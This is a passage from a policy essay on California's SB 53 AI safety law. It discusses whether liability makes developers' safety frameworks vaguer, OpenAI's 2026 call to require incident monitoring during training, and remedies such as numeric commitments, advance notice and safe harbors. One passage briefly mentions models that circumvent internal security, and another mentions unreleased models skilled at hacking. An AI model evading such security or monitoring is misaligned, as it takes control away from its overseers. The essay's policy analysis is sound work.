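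Privacy law is a closer comparison for SB 53's content requirements. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal et al., 2020) compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The policies became much longer, covered more of the required subjects and became more specific on average, though some covered more subjects in vaguer terms. These were responses to a new law rather than to fines against particular companies. The GDPR also prescribes contents in more detail than SB 53 does, so SB 53 may do less to make frameworks specific.

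Climate goals are the clearest example of companies going silent, though the evidence is less systematic. In June 2024 Canada's Parliament passed a law requiring companies to substantiate their environmental claims. Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website and blamed the law. In November 2025 the government proposed repealing parts of the law, saying that some companies had slowed or reversed their environmental efforts. But Canada's competition authority had already opened an inquiry into Pathways' advertising, so some of the deleted claims may have been misleading.

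South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies for a 2022 report and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. The survey doesn't show how much of this came from fear of lawsuits rather than fear of criticism. A large AI developer can't take down its whole framework the way Pathways took down its website, because SB 53 requires it to publish one. It is more likely to say less in blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies.

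### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

OpenAI's request to California on August 21, 2026, suggests that liability does not simply make developers want fewer obligations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the Hugging Face breach had not triggered SB 53's disclosure rules.

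A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted a lighter burden. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that developers could satisfy California's requirements by joining a comparable federal or European arrangement, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, suggests that the new request could help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after the breach. He also quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who thinks expensive rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, so it might benefit from mandatory monitoring. Kimura's explanation also depends on California extending the new rules to smaller companies,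 because SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Next Web, the journalist Pranav Dixit takes a more cynical view, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

OpenAI may also want its rivals to take on burdens it has already accepted. It did not give Fortune this reason, but it has said that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." In arguing for national rules, OpenAI said that labs need "shared standards, including regarding when development should slow or stop." These explanations are compatible. Its request for national rules also doesn't contradict the argument that liability encourages vagueness, because a company can dislike being penalized for promising more than its rivals and still welcome a rule that binds all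 of them.

### Could the law reward candor?

Requiring every large developer to publish specific information would leave less room for vagueness. In December 2025 Anthropic called for a federal law with minimum standards, though it wanted them to be "flexible" and "lightweight." The privacy study suggests a list of topics isn't enough. A stronger rule could require figures, such as the share of internal test runs a developer monitors. Larkfield could then lawfully publish "80 percent" and would be liable only if the number was wrong.

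If a framework promised a specific number, someone would still have to check it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on their promises, recommends clearly defined commitments with public verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

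Another remedy is to require notice before a company weakens a promise. SB 53 lets developers publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. If Larkfield instead had to publish the change 30 days before it took effect, customers and employees could object before Larkfield released the model without safeguard S. But companies are less willing to make promises that are harder to withdraw, so a notice rule would work best alongside rules on what a framework must contain.

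Lawmakers could also protect candid estimates of risk. Congress did something similar in 1998, when companies feared lawsuits over what they said about their computers' ability to handle the year 2000. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act protected many such statements from private suits. To overcome that protection, a claimant generally needed clear and convincing evidence that the company knew a statement was false, meant to mislead or was reckless. The 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements to investors offers some evidence that such protection encourages disclosure. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform* (2001), found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after the safe harbor became law, though the technology boom may have contributed.

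SB 53's good-faith exception already protects companies from state fines for some honest mistakes. A broader rule could protect Larkfield's opinion that the remaining risk is low, but not its factual claim that it monitors every run, which it can check. The rule should also let injured people use risk estimates as evidence of what the company knew. If Larkfield had privately estimated that an attack was likely and released the model anyway, the commuter would need that estimate to prove conscious disregard for people's safety.
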